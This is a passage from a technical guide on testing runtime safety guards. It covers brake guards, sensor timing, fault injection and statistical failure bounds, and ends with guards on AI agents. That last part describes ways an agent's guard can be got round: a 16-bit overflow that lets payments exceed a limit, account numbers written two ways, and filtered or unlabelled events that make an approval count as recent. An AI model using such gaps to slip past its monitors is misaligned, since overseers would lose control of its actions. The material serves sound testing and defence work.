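Moving code to another processor can break arithmetic that has passed every test. In C, the size of an ordinary integer depends on the processor and its compiler. If the brake guard squares a 16-bit speed code, a laptop multiplies in 32 bits and gets the right answer, so a full sweep on the laptop finds nothing wrong. On a small microcontroller with 16-bit integers, the same source line produces the overflow from the earlier examples.

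The sweep can run on the microcontroller instead. If the chip steps through the inputs itself and needs 10 microseconds for each, all 4,194,304 cases take 42 seconds. The chip can send back one bit per decision, 512 kilobytes in total, to be compared with an oracle on the laptop.

Real sensors also deliver their readings at different times. If the guard combines a fresh speed with a distance that is 0.1 s old, a car at 20 m/s is 2 m closer to the obstacle than the input indicates, which uses up the whole margin. A frozen reading is worse, because if the radar fails and its last value, 60 m, stays in memory, the guard won't trip at 20 m/s however close the obstacle gets. A desktop simulation that updates every value at the same instant hides both faults.

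In *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues tested monitors for the aircraft maker Volocopter first on log files, then with simulated systems, then on the aircraft's own computing hardware, and in some cases in flight. Most timing faults appeared only once the systems were simulated, and the hardware added more. One monitor determines the phase of flight from sensors that report at different rates. To align their readings, it calculates how much of the last second each condition held for, instead of comparing the latest values. This averaging makes the monitor slower to register a change, which is acceptable for labelling flight phases but not for a brake guard.

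#### Competition for the processor

A neural network and a guard on the same chip compete for memory and cache, so the guard may be fast on average but occasionally very late. This variation in timing is called jitter. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Federico Nesti and colleagues try to prevent it with a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into separate virtual machines. One machine runs the neural network under Linux, while the other runs the guard and the fallback and controls the motors and the sensors the guard relies on. Each machine has its own processor cores and memory, and the hypervisor also partitions the cache and reserves memory bandwidth.

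They tested the design on two physical systems rather than on a bench with simulated surroundings. The first is a pendulum on a motor-driven arm. The controller has to send a new command every 4 ms to keep the pendulum upright. The guard computes an instability index from the pendulum's position and speed, and switches to a simple controller when the index reaches the edge of the region from which that controller can recover. In 10,000 samples, computing the index never took more than 0.382 microseconds. The round trip from the guard's machine to the neural network, including the network's calculation, took between 289 and 3,976 microseconds.

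The slowest trip therefore finished 24 microseconds before the 4 ms deadline. Nesti and colleagues note that the maximum is below the deadline, but at one sample per command, their 10,000 samples cover only 40 seconds. If the samples are independent, finding none late is still compatible with a true rate of 3 late results in 10,000, or about one missed deadline every 13 seconds.

A late answer from the network isn't necessarily dangerous here, because the guard can switch to the fallback if no fresh command has arrived. A late guard would be much more serious, so a tester would load the Linux side with as much computation and memory traffic as it can take and measure the guard's timing under that load.

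Hardware limits also affected the guard's rule. To guarantee stability, the guard should check where the pendulum will be after the next command, since one bad command could carry it out of the recoverable region. Nesti and colleagues left this prediction out, partly because of the strict limits on time and resources. They argue that their estimate of the region is cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. Omitting the prediction is reasonable for a pendulum, but a proof of the complete design would not apply to the version they ran.

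#### Silence and failed handovers

A guard can also fail without any symptom. On a clear road, a brake guard with a loose power cable looks the same as a working one, because neither brakes. A common remedy is for the guard to send a "safe" message every few milliseconds and for the brake unit to brake the car to a halt if the messages stop. Testers then pull the cable and check whether the car brakes.

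The handover to the fallback can also fail, even when the guard trips correctly. *Compiling Spatial Certificates into Temporal Contracts for Latency-Aware Control* (2026) proves that a system stays safe despite slow computation, but assumes that the switch to the fallback is instantaneous. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) measured a real switch from driving functions on a remote computer to those on the car itself. The switch took 95.76 ms on average when the local software started from an inactive state. At 20 m/s, the car travels 1.9 m in that time, which is almost the brake guard's entire margin. The switch was faster when the local planner was already running at a low rate.

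In the Volocopter project, the monitor reports a violation if a remote-control computer loses its main controller and does not switch to the secondary one within 200 ms.

*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI in robots and other machines, notes that a shared sensing or timing fault can invalidate both the guard's decision to allow a command and the assumptions behind the fallback. It therefore calls for testing both the individual parts and the whole system. For example, if the brake guard's fallback steered around obstacles using the same radar as the guard, each part could pass its own tests with a working radar, but a radar failure would still disable both.

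### Decision time and time to act

The delay that decides whether the car stops runs from the start of the hazard to effective braking. A guard's own calculation may be a tiny part of it. An invented breakdown of the 0.5 s delay might look like this:

| Stage | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| Wait for the next distance reading | 100 ms |
| Processing inside the sensor | 60 ms |
| The guard's decision | 0.01 ms |
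| Messages to the brakes | 40 ms |
| Build-up of brake pressure | 300 ms |

At 20 m/s, a guard that decided a thousand times faster would shorten the stopping distance by 0.2 mm, but a faster brake pump could shorten it by several metres.

The gap is extreme in *TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026), which presents a hardware monitor for image classifiers, built on an FPGA. For each image, the monitor receives eight numbers, such as the average of the input values, the largest value inside one layer of the network and the network's confidence in its answer. It compares them with the ranges found on normal images. The comparison takes two clock cycles, or 14.6 nanoseconds at the shortest clock period the design achieves.

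That figure leaves out the time needed to calculate the eight numbers, which is done on an ordinary processor beside the FPGA. The monitor raises its alarm only when at least two of the last three images look abnormal. With a camera that delivers ten images a second, the second abnormal image arrives at least 0.1 s after the first, nearly seven million times the decision latency. The speed of the dedicated hardware therefore makes almost no difference to when a car would brake. The advantage of using it is that other software can't delay the comparison.

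Monitors that use large models can be too slow. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey of robots controlled by such models, says these monitors make about one check per second and warns that the computing time may cause the collision they should prevent. At that rate, a car moving at 20 m/s travels about 20 m between checks.

The tests of Nesti and colleagues' second system, a four-wheeled rover, come closer to covering the whole chain. The rover's guard reads distances from a lidar that scans every 100 ms. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the guard triggered a stop within one scan. At its top speed of about 3 m/s, the rover travels 0.3 m in that time, before its wheels begin to slow. The corridor floor was slippery, so the team chose the guard's distance thresholds by experiment and checked them by driving the rover towards a wall or obstacle at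 close to top speed. Unlike timing the software alone, this test includes the sensor, the computer, the motors and the sliding wheels.

Sometimes the useful figure is how much time remains after the warning. *Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) reports that under the hardest pushes, its monitor predicted a simulated robot's falls with high confidence an average of 0.58 s before the torso hit the ground. Some falls must have left less time, and a fallback needs to be fast enough for the shortest warning it will get. The paper also demonstrates the monitor on a real robot, but only qualitatively.

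*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) recommends measuring the worst reaction and stopping times for each hazard on the target hardware. Longer times than those measured may still be possible. The same limit applies to tests of mathematical functions with too many inputs to sweep, where the worst result found may not be the worst that exists.

### Fault injection

Waiting for a radar to fail on the bench could take years, so testers cause the failure themselves. Fault injection starts with a list of faults, preferably from an analysis of how each part can break. For the brake guard, the list might begin like this:

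| Fault | How the tester injects it | Expected response |
|---|---|---|
| Distance reading freezes | The bench repeats the last message | Guard rejects the old reading and brakes |
| Speed arrives 0.2 s late | The bench holds messages back | Guard detects the old time stamp and brakes |
| Guard's program stops | A debugger halts the processor | Brake unit gets no "safe" message and brakes |
| Bit flips in a stored constant | A debugger alters the memory | Guard's check of its constants fails and it brakes |
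| Brake line breaks | A relay opens the circuit | Brake unit gets no "safe" message and brakes |

The tester injects each fault at several moments and speeds. A frozen distance reading may have no effect for minutes on an empty road, but if it occurs 50 m from an obstacle at 20 m/s, the guard should trip within about half a second. For every run, the tester records whether the guard detected the fault, how long detection took, how long it then took to brake, and whether the car stopped safely.

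The place of a fault matters as much as its type. Suppose the guard stores its deceleration of 6 m/s² in four bits, as 0110. Flipping one bit, from first to last, changes the value to 14, 2, 4 or 7 m/s², which moves the threshold at 20 m/s from 41.3 m to 22.3, 108, 58 or 36.6 m respectively. Flipping the first or last bit makes the guard brake too late, while flipping either middle bit makes it brake too early. A tester who flipped only the middle bits would see only early braking and wrongly conclude that bit flips are not dangerous.

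Sateesan and Dushku found a similar split in a small image classifier. They flipped between 1 and 500 random bits in its stored weights, in three separate series. When the weights were ordinary 32-bit numbers, eight of the 18 corrupted models were as accurate as before, and the monitor flagged about 1% of their images, the same as for an uncorrupted model. The other ten lost between 50 and 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 88% of their images on average. The number of flips did not reliably predict the damage, since ten flips ruined the classifier in one series and 200 did not reduce its accuracy in another.

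In one of the paper's test series with 8-bit numbers, 100 bit flips ruined the classifier, 200 left it intact and 500 ruined it again. The paper describes the flips as cumulative, so a later flip would have had to repair the damage. The chance of that is far below one in a thousand, because the flips could hit any of roughly five million bits. Either the description or the results may therefore contain a mistake.

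The rule of two in three images has a 99% chance of catching even the least conspicuous of the harmful 32-bit cases within twelve images. On a healthy model, it gives a false alarm in about 3 of every 10,000 three-image windows, or once every few minutes at ten images a second. That is far too often for a guard that brakes. A stricter rule of four in six would give a false alarm about once every eleven days and still have a 94% chance of catching the same case within twelve images. These calculations assume that each image is independent of the last, which is rarely true of a camera on a moving car. Sateesan and Dushku say that choosing a rule requires testing on images in their natural order.

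#### Why the result depends on the list

If a guard detects 95% of injected faults, that figure depends on which faults were injected as well as on the guard. Gautham and colleagues tested two monitors on a simulated drive. One checks the sensor data and trips if the relative speed changes by more than 1 m/s between samples 0.1 s apart. The other checks whether the controller brakes when it should. When the team falsified the speed at 3.1 s and 4.4 s, only the data monitor caught the faults, although the controller compensated and the car didn't crash. In another run, the controller failed to brake harder at 2.7 s and the car crashed. Only the second monitor caught that fault. The data monitor would therefore score 100% if the test included only speed jumps like these, and zero if it included only controller faults like this one.

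The list can make a monitor look better than it is, even within one type of fault. For example, a false speed that drifts by 0.9 m/s per sample stays below the data monitor's limit but is wrong by 9 m/s after a second. The monitor might also trip on correct data, because the relative speed can jump by far more than 1 m/s at once when a pedestrian steps out and replaces the car ahead as the nearest hazard.

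The 88% for corrupted weights has the same limitation. At the same setting, Sateesan and Dushku's monitor flagged only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar dataset and 1.3% of successful attacks of one standard kind. Sateesan and Dushku also excluded faults in the processor's arithmetic, in the calculation of the eight numbers and in the monitor itself, although a real bit flip can occur in any of these places.

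An injected fault can also test less than its name suggests. To simulate an attack on the rover, Nesti and colleagues doubled the network's speed commands, and the guard limited the speed as intended. But they sent the change through a channel they had built for the purpose, and acknowledge that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. The test shows how the guard handles bad commands, but not whether the hypervisor would keep an attacker out of the guard's machine.

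### What the bench still simulates

A hardware-in-the-loop bench usually feeds the guard digital messages instead of radar echoes, so it can't reveal whether the real radar misses motorcycles. The simulated car's braking is only as accurate as its model. The bench also leaves out vibration, heat and a weak battery unless someone adds them. Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo (2026), in *AI Sandboxes*, conclude that such a rig provides evidence about real code, devices and timing, but can't by itself establish how the system behaves in the field.

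Testers can replace more of the simulation with real hardware, for example by connecting a real brake pump and measuring its pressure. Singh and colleagues describe a stand on which a warehouse robot's real gripper handles a real load in a simulated warehouse. The experimenter injects delays, and a relay activates if the contact force is too high. Contact with people and untested combinations of delays remain open risks.

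Some test benches replay recordings instead of simulating a vehicle. Baumeister and colleagues replayed flight data on the actual hardware, which reproduces the irregular timing of real sensors. Like any test on recordings, a replay can show whether the monitor detects a problem but not whether the system recovers from it.

Tests with real hardware also have to run in real time. A desktop simulator can run a minute of driving in a second, but the control unit's clock and the brake pump can't be sped up to match. The simulator can't fall behind the hardware either. If it takes longer than a tenth of a second to calculate a tenth of a second of driving, it adds a delay that the real car wouldn't have.

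At one minute per run, including the reset, a bench completes 1,440 runs a day. Testing 50 faults in 1,000 driving situations takes 35 days. Testing every pair of those faults in the same situations takes more than two years, and a sweep of the brake guard's 4,194,304 input pairs would take eight years. Extra benches shorten the testing time but cost money, so testers do the sweep on the bare processor, use simulation to find the worst situations, and save the bench for faults of timing, wiring and handover.

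## Statistical testing when the inputs cannot be listed

A tester can sweep the brake guard because it reads only 22 bits. If the designers replaced its distance sensor with a camera, the guard would have to find the obstacle in an image. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 24,576 bits, which makes about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images. Text also has too many possible inputs to sweep. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10⁵⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 tokens.

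Testers cannot sweep either set, so they estimate how often the monitor fails from a sample. Three other difficulties affect the estimate's reliability more than the number of inputs does.

### What makes an input space open

A filter can be verified even when it has too many possible inputs to list. For example, a filter that blocks every text containing the word "cyanide" has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible inputs of 100 tokens, but its rule is complete, and an engineer can prove that a few lines of search code are correct for all of them. A filter that blocks help with poisoning someone receives the same strings, but nobody can write down its rule, and two careful people will label some requests differently. It should allow requests from a crime novelist, a chemistry teacher and a worried parent, and block a harmful request even if it never names a poison.

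Images have the same problem. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) raises the question of how to specify that an image contains a car. In practice, developers specify it with labelled examples, which never cover every case. They have to assume that an input between two known examples should get a response between the two known responses. This assumption easily fails for language, where adding "not" to a sentence can reverse the right answer.

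The second difficulty is that nobody knows how often each input will occur. If a program always responds the same way to a given input, its failure rate depends on how often it receives the inputs it gets wrong. Suppose a camera monitor fails on 5% of night images and 0.1% of day images. If 10% of the test images show night, the tester measures a failure rate of 0.59%. In a northern winter, when 40% of the driving happens in the dark, the same monitor fails on 2.06% of images.

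New kinds of input also appear over time. A detector trained before electric scooters became common had no examples of them in its training data, and a text filter receives new slang, new drug names and new phrasings that attackers invent. The National Academies call such settings open worlds.

### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor fails on a share p of the cases it meets in use. A tester draws n cases at random from that use and checks each one. The chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the failure rate at which a clean result would be a 5% fluke, set this equal to 0.05 and take logarithms:

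n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n. This is called the rule of three. If n trials produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A bound of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6, and the same bound needs about 46,000 trials.

The 95% confidence applies to the test procedure. If the true failure rate were above 1 in 10,000, a run of 30,000 tests without a failure would happen at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that this particular monitor has a 95% probability of being good enough, because that probability also depends on what the tester knew beforehand.

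For 100 clean runs the rule gives an upper bound of 3%, slightly below the 3.6% that Yang and Wang calculated for their pedestrian monitor. Their figure is higher because they used a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one end. Both figures are correct, but a reader comparing two test reports needs to know which kind of bound each one uses.

One failure raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. If the tester repairs the fault, the earlier trials were run on a different program. She can't delete the failure and keep the 29,999 passes, because the repair may have broken something else.

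#### What counts as a trial

To bound the rate of missed detections, the tester needs all 30,000 trials to be hazardous cases. If one request in a thousand is hazardous, she has to collect 30 million requests to find them. Even with a miss rate of 1 in 10,000, a filter that receives 200,000 harmful requests a day could still miss 20 of them.

The trials must also be independent. A camera at 30 frames a second records 30,000 frames in less than 17 minutes, but if the monitor misses a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably miss them in the next. If the 30,000 frames come from 100 clips, and the monitor either succeeds or fails throughout each clip, the tester has only 100 independent trials and a bound of 3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the statistics to tests that may influence each other. In its self-driving example, consecutive failures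 increase the amount of further testing an assessor needs.

Someone also has to know the right answer for each case. If labelers make one mistake in a thousand, 30,000 labels will contain about 30 mistakes, while a monitor that fails once in 10,000 cases will fail about three times. The tester can recheck every case where the label and the monitor disagree, but this won't catch cases where both are wrong in the same way.

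### Failure rates too low to test

Testing for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials, which is practical. A common requirement for critical equipment on airliners is far stricter, at less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) defend this requirement as reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

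Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), calculated how long it would take to test for a rate of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single unit would run for an average of 1.14 million years before it failed. With 10,000 units running side by side, the average wait for the first failure would be 114 years, and one failure is far too few for a firm estimate. By the rule of three, claiming the target rate with 95% confidence would require 30 billion hours of testing without a failure.

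Running the tests faster than real time helps only systems that receive inputs rarely. If a test takes 0.1 s, a program that gets one input a month in use needs 16 days of testing, and one that gets an input every hour needs 32 years. A flight controller gets ten or more inputs a second, so it still needs a million years. Butler and Finelli add that systems with infrequent inputs usually take longer to process each one, which cancels much of the time saved.

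#### Extrapolating from the bugs already fixed

Engineers often plot how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the curve. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli used, the failure rate per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the aviation target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

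Testing finds the frequent faults first, so those that remain tend to be rare. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error roughly once in 5,000 years of execution. Removing one such fault hardly changes the failure rate, and a system may contain thousands of them.

#### Adding a second monitor

The failures of two monitors are usually not independent, even when separate teams build them, because some inputs are hard for both. If the failures were independent, two monitors that each miss one hazard in 1,000 would both miss only one in a million. Suppose instead that 1% of hazards are hard, and that each monitor misses a random tenth of the hard ones and none of the others. Each monitor still misses one hazard in 1,000, but both miss the same one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate for independent failures. Measuring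 this overlap directly requires as many trials as testing the pair as a single system.

#### Even odds

Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer with no prior knowledge should expect after t₀ hours without a failure. On their model, the chance of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of another t₀ hours without failure is therefore one half. After 1,000 such hours, the chance of a further million is about 0.1%. Even odds of a billion hours without failure require observing a billion first, unless there is other strong evidence.

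Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that they had never proposed a fixed limit on what can be tested, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, though later writers often credited their earlier paper with one. The limit depends on the system and the budget, and faster computers had moved it by making very long simulated tests possible. With billions of simulated trials, however, the doubt becomes whether the simulator and the test oracle are right. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while accepting that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

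#### Miles on the road

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the fleet 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years, and about 96 deaths would occur in that time. Reported crashes are more frequent, at 190 per 100 million miles, so the same fleet could show in under a month that its crash rate is no higher than that, if it had no crashes.

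Derek Jones objected to the 100-car fleet on a safety engineers' mailing list in December 2025. He pointed out that 100,000 cars driving one hour a day would cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years, and called the figure of 400 years silly. His arithmetic is right, but Strigini (2025) answered in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that the study is about whether a car is safe enough to allow into mass use, and a fleet of 100,000 is already mass use. A regulator can't wait for that evidence before approving the car, because collecting it would already expose the public to the risk.

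Strigini concedes that the calculation assumes that the car and the roads do not change, which is normally false. He still finds it useful, because a claim that fails even under the most favourable assumptions is clearly too strong.

### Counting what the tester already knew

Developers already have some evidence about a car before it goes on the road. Bayesian methods use that evidence to assign a probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities with the test results. But if the tests produce few or no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and an assessor can seldom justify a complete set of them.

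Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. In their conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is at or below some engineering target ε. The method then finds the least favourable starting probabilities that fit this statement. With no failures in the test, the worst case is that a good system only just meets the target and a bad one is only just worse than the rate p that the assessor wants to claim. To reach a final confidence c, the test needs about

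n = ln[ c(1 − θ) / ((1 − c)θ) ] / (p − ε)

trials without a failure. Take a claim of 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence, and a target of 1 in 100,000:

| Confidence before the test | Failure-free trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | 0 |

An assessor who starts with 90% confidence needs little more than a quarter of the trials that the rule of three requires. The target based on the death rate of human drivers is a hundred times lower, and there the same starting confidence cuts the required distance from 275 million miles to about 69 million. But the last row of the table shows that an assessor who starts at 95% needs no test, so whoever sets the starting figure largely decides the outcome.

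Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulations, on the record of similar systems, and on the verification of simple safety subsystems that use no machine learning. The original brake guard is such a subsystem, so its sweeps and proofs would count towards θ. The version with a camera has no comparable evidence, so the method helps least with monitors of this kind, which are the hardest to test.

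#### When a failure does occur

In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) applied the method to a monitor that either allows or overrides a car's driving software. The monitor can fail by a false alarm or by a missed detection. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the total error rate is tiny, but has no evidence about how it divides between the two kinds of error. The assessor must then allow for the possibility that a monitor with such a low error rate never gives false alarms. Under that assumption, one false alarm proves that the error rate isn't tiny, so confidence drops to zero and no number of later successes restores it.

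If the log records failures but not their kind, the same assessor's confidence recovers after enough successes. The assessor ends up more confident with less information, so Salako and Muhammad call conclusions from coarse logs dangerously optimistic. The assessor can keep confidence from falling to zero by first justifying the assumption that even a good monitor makes each kind of error at some minimum rate, such as 10⁻¹⁵.

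An analyst can't tell from detailed logs alone whether each intervention was needed. The analyst has to use a model to estimate how the drive would have gone without it, and the method doesn't account for errors in that estimate.

### Testing by class of scenario

Most random trials test ordinary cases. Suppose a camera monitor operates in clear daylight 90% of the time, at night 9.9% and in fog 0.1%. Of 30,000 random trials, about 30 are in fog, and if all 30 pass, the failure rate in fog could still be as high as 10%. The tester could instead run 10,000 trials in each of the three conditions. If all of them pass, the upper bound on the failure rate in fog falls to 0.03%.

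However, the bound on the overall failure rate gets worse. If the monitor's failures are all in daylight, only 10,000 trials could have revealed them, so the overall bound is 0.9 × 3/10,000, or 2.7 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10,000 from the random sample. In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) also conclude, from models that estimate a probability of failure per scenario, that neither testing by scenario nor testing by mile is always better.

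Separate results for each class also let the developers recalculate the overall rate without repeating the tests if the car moves to a city where fog is 20 times as common. This works only if the fog there is similar to the fog in the tests, the share assigned to each class is right and the list of classes is complete. A class that nobody listed, such as wildfire smoke, gets no trials and a weight of zero in the overall rate.

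#### Weighted sampling

The weights in importance sampling, explained in the section on simulation, depend on the real probability of the conditions. If ice occurs on one drive in 200 instead of the one in 1,000 assumed there, the crash estimate is five times too low. Engineers can measure such probabilities for temperature or a car's speed, but nobody knows the probability of a particular sentence or street scene.

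Weights are reliable when the tester samples from a log of real use, because she sets the sampling rates herself. Suppose a text filter lets through 998,000 requests, of which 8,000 scored just below the threshold. She labels half of those 8,000 and finds 40 harmful ones. She labels 1% of the other 990,000 and finds two. The estimate is 40 × 2 + 2 × 100 = 280 missed detections, and it takes 13,900 labels instead of nearly a million.

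Most of that total comes from the two missed requests found by random sampling among the low scores, and finding two is compatible with about 24 to 720 missed requests in that group. The tester can narrow this range by labelling more of the low scores. But the estimate covers only the period of the log, and next month's users may ask for other things.

### Restricting where the system may operate

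An operational design domain states the conditions under which a system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight and good weather. Limiting the system to these conditions reduces the number of scenarios and makes their frequencies more stable, so a test of reasonable size can represent them better. A bank can similarly restrict a chatbot to questions about accounts.

The restriction helps only if something keeps the system inside the domain. A limit on a measured quantity is easy to enforce. For example, the brake guard could check the speed and not operate above 47 m/s, and a sweep would verify that check. A car needs a camera and a learned classifier to recognise fog, and the National Academies point out that this detector will also make errors. The bank's chatbot needs a classifier to recognise questions that aren't about accounts, because users can type anything.

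Errors in this domain detector can cause more failures than everything else. Suppose a monitor fails once in a million cases inside its domain and once in a hundred outside it. If the car is outside the domain 1% of the time and the detector misses 5% of those cases, the misses add 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.01, or five failures in a million. That is five times the failure rate the developers tested inside the domain. New kinds of object also appear inside the domain, such as a novel vehicle on a motorway in good weather.

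#### Known and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, addresses dangers that arise when every part works as designed but the design isn't good enough, as with the brake guard on a wet road. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developers know about them. Developers test the known hazardous scenarios and change the design or restrict its use until the remaining risk is acceptable. They also search for unknown hazardous scenarios. Salako and Muhammad note that the standard also calls for measures after release.

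Nobody can list unknown scenarios, but the Good–Turing estimate gives a rough measure of how often they occur. The chance that the next observation will be of a new kind is about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If 40 kinds of event each happened only once in 10,000 hours of driving, the next hour has about a 0.4% chance of bringing a new kind.

This estimate assumes that the hours are independent and that conditions do not change. It also depends on how finely someone divides events into kinds, and it does not show whether the next new event will be harmless, such as a parade float, or dangerous, such as a person lying in the road.

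### Detectors for unfamiliar inputs

A monitor can't be tested on inputs that nobody has thought of, but an out-of-distribution detector, or novelty detector, is meant to detect such inputs and trigger the fallback. It typically measures how far the numbers a neural network computes internally for an image lie from those for the training images, and trips when the distance exceeds a threshold. The National Academies recommend such a detector for every learned component.

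Such a detector is also a runtime monitor whose inputs cannot be listed. It can miss whatever its underlying network does not represent, and a network learns to represent only what its training task requires. If all the training images show clean roads, the network may not represent the road surface, and the detector would then classify an oil spill as familiar. The maze guard of Mootz and colleagues, described earlier, failed in a similar way when its compressed image left out the block.

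Measured detection rates can be low. Sateesan and Dushku's hardware monitor flagged only 13.6% of images from an unfamiliar dataset. It trips when at least two of three images are flagged, so it would trip on about 5% of three-image windows from that dataset if the images are independent. The monitor uses only eight summary numbers from the network, and a detector that uses more information may do much better.

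Even a good detector of unfamiliar images raises mostly false alarms when such images are rare. Suppose it catches 95% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags 5% of familiar ones, and one image in a thousand is unfamiliar. Out of 100,000 images, it catches 95 unfamiliar ones and raises 4,995 false alarms. A car that braked at every alarm would be undriveable. An unfamiliar image also isn't necessarily dangerous, and most dangers on the road, such as a car pulling out too early, look familiar.

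The National Academies describe a paradox in testing the detector. Once developers have collected examples of a new kind of object, they would normally add them to the training data, so the kind is no longer new. The usual solution is to keep some kinds out of training and check whether the detector flags them.

The sample size is then the number of kinds, however many images there are of each. If a tester holds back 20 kinds of object with 5,000 images each, and the detector recognises all 20 as new, the 95% upper bound on the share of new kinds it would miss is still 14%. This bound assumes that the 20 are a random sample of the new kinds that will appear in future, and the National Academies state that nobody can test that assumption before deployment.

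They therefore call for developers to keep recording the novelties that a system encounters, collecting data on them and retraining the system. Strictly, each retraining produces a new system, so the count of failure-free trials restarts at zero.

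## Tests of guards on language models and AI agents

A guard on an AI agent usually combines rules that a program can check exactly with rules that depend on meaning. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. It may send each recipient only a limited amount per day, must send nothing once the user withdraws access, and must never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list. A program can check the amounts, the withdrawal and the list by comparing numbers and names. The guard needs a classifier or another language model to decide whether an email contains personal data, and either will sometimes be wrong.

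Only the part of the guard that judges meaning has an open-ended range of inputs. The rest resembles the brake guard, and testers can check it almost as thoroughly.

### Rules that a program can check

Suppose the limit is 500 euros per recipient per day, in whole euros, and the guard receives each amount as a 16-bit number. It keeps a running total for each recipient and refuses any payment that would take the total above 500. The 501 possible totals and 65,536 possible amounts make about 33 million cases, which take about 33 seconds to test at a million tests a second. If the programmer stores the sum in 16 bits, the sweep finds that a recipient who has already received 500 euros can get another 65,535, because the sum wraps round to 499 and the guard allows the payment.

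Testing one recipient covers all the others only if the code keeps their totals separate and treats them alike, which someone has to confirm by reading the code. For example, if the guard treats the same account number with and without spaces as two recipients, the agent can send 500 euros using each version, and the sweep won't reveal it.

Rules about the order of actions depend on what happened earlier, so they have to be tested on sequences of events. Ferrando (2026), in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All*, tested a monitor for an agent that repairs computer systems. The agent may carry out a repair only if an approval came at most six steps earlier and a saved checkpoint at most three steps earlier. It also must not publish a report that contains a secret. Ferrando ran the monitor on all 1,554 possible sequences of up to four events, using six kinds of event, and compared its verdict at every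 step with that of a separately written program. All 5,910 verdicts matched.

An approval cannot expire within four events, so Ferrando also tested 35 combinations of approval and checkpoint ages on both sides of the limits. The monitor allowed the repair only when both were recent enough. Testing every history of up to nine events would have included these cases and taken about 12 million runs.

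For each rule that comes from a law, Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, generate at least one scenario in which the agent should apply the rule and one in which it should reject a violation. If a rule contains a number, such as the $10,000 reporting threshold in US banking, they add cases just above and below it. Their scenarios covered 48.3% of the legal requirements they had listed, compared with 33.1% for a common method that starts from invented customers. Their coverage was not clearly better than that from simply asking a language model for scenarios. More than half of the requirements still had no test, a large gap for rules that are already written down.

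### When the event never reaches the rule

A guard with a correct rule still fails if it doesn't receive the facts it needs. Tuan and Sanyal describe a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent missed two matches with a UN sanctions list because a misconfigured step dropped the diacritics from Vietnamese names. A test that fed names directly into the list comparison would have bypassed this step and missed the error.

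Ferrando states the general condition that a monitor must be able to distinguish two histories if they require different answers. If both histories produce the same observations, no monitor limited to those observations can answer both correctly, however well it has been tested.

In one of Ferrando's experiments, the agent needed approval for a particular incident before reporting on it. The test included six unsafe reports and two safe ones, and the rule stayed the same while the information available to the guard varied. With complete information, the guard stopped all six unsafe reports and allowed both safe ones. Without the label that identified the incident, it allowed a report on one incident because of an approval for another. When it received events from the reporting tool but not from the approval tool, it refused both safe reports.

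Filtering can also change what a rule means. The six-step limit counts the events that reach the monitor. If an engineer later filters out routine diagnostic events to save computing time, fewer events arrive and an approval that should have expired can still count as recent.

Ferrando also proves that a guard prevents every unsafe effect under four conditions:

- Every action that has an effect passes through the guard.
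- The guard checks and releases actions one at a time.
- It rejects every unsafe action.
- A rejection, or a failure of the guard itself, actually stops the action.

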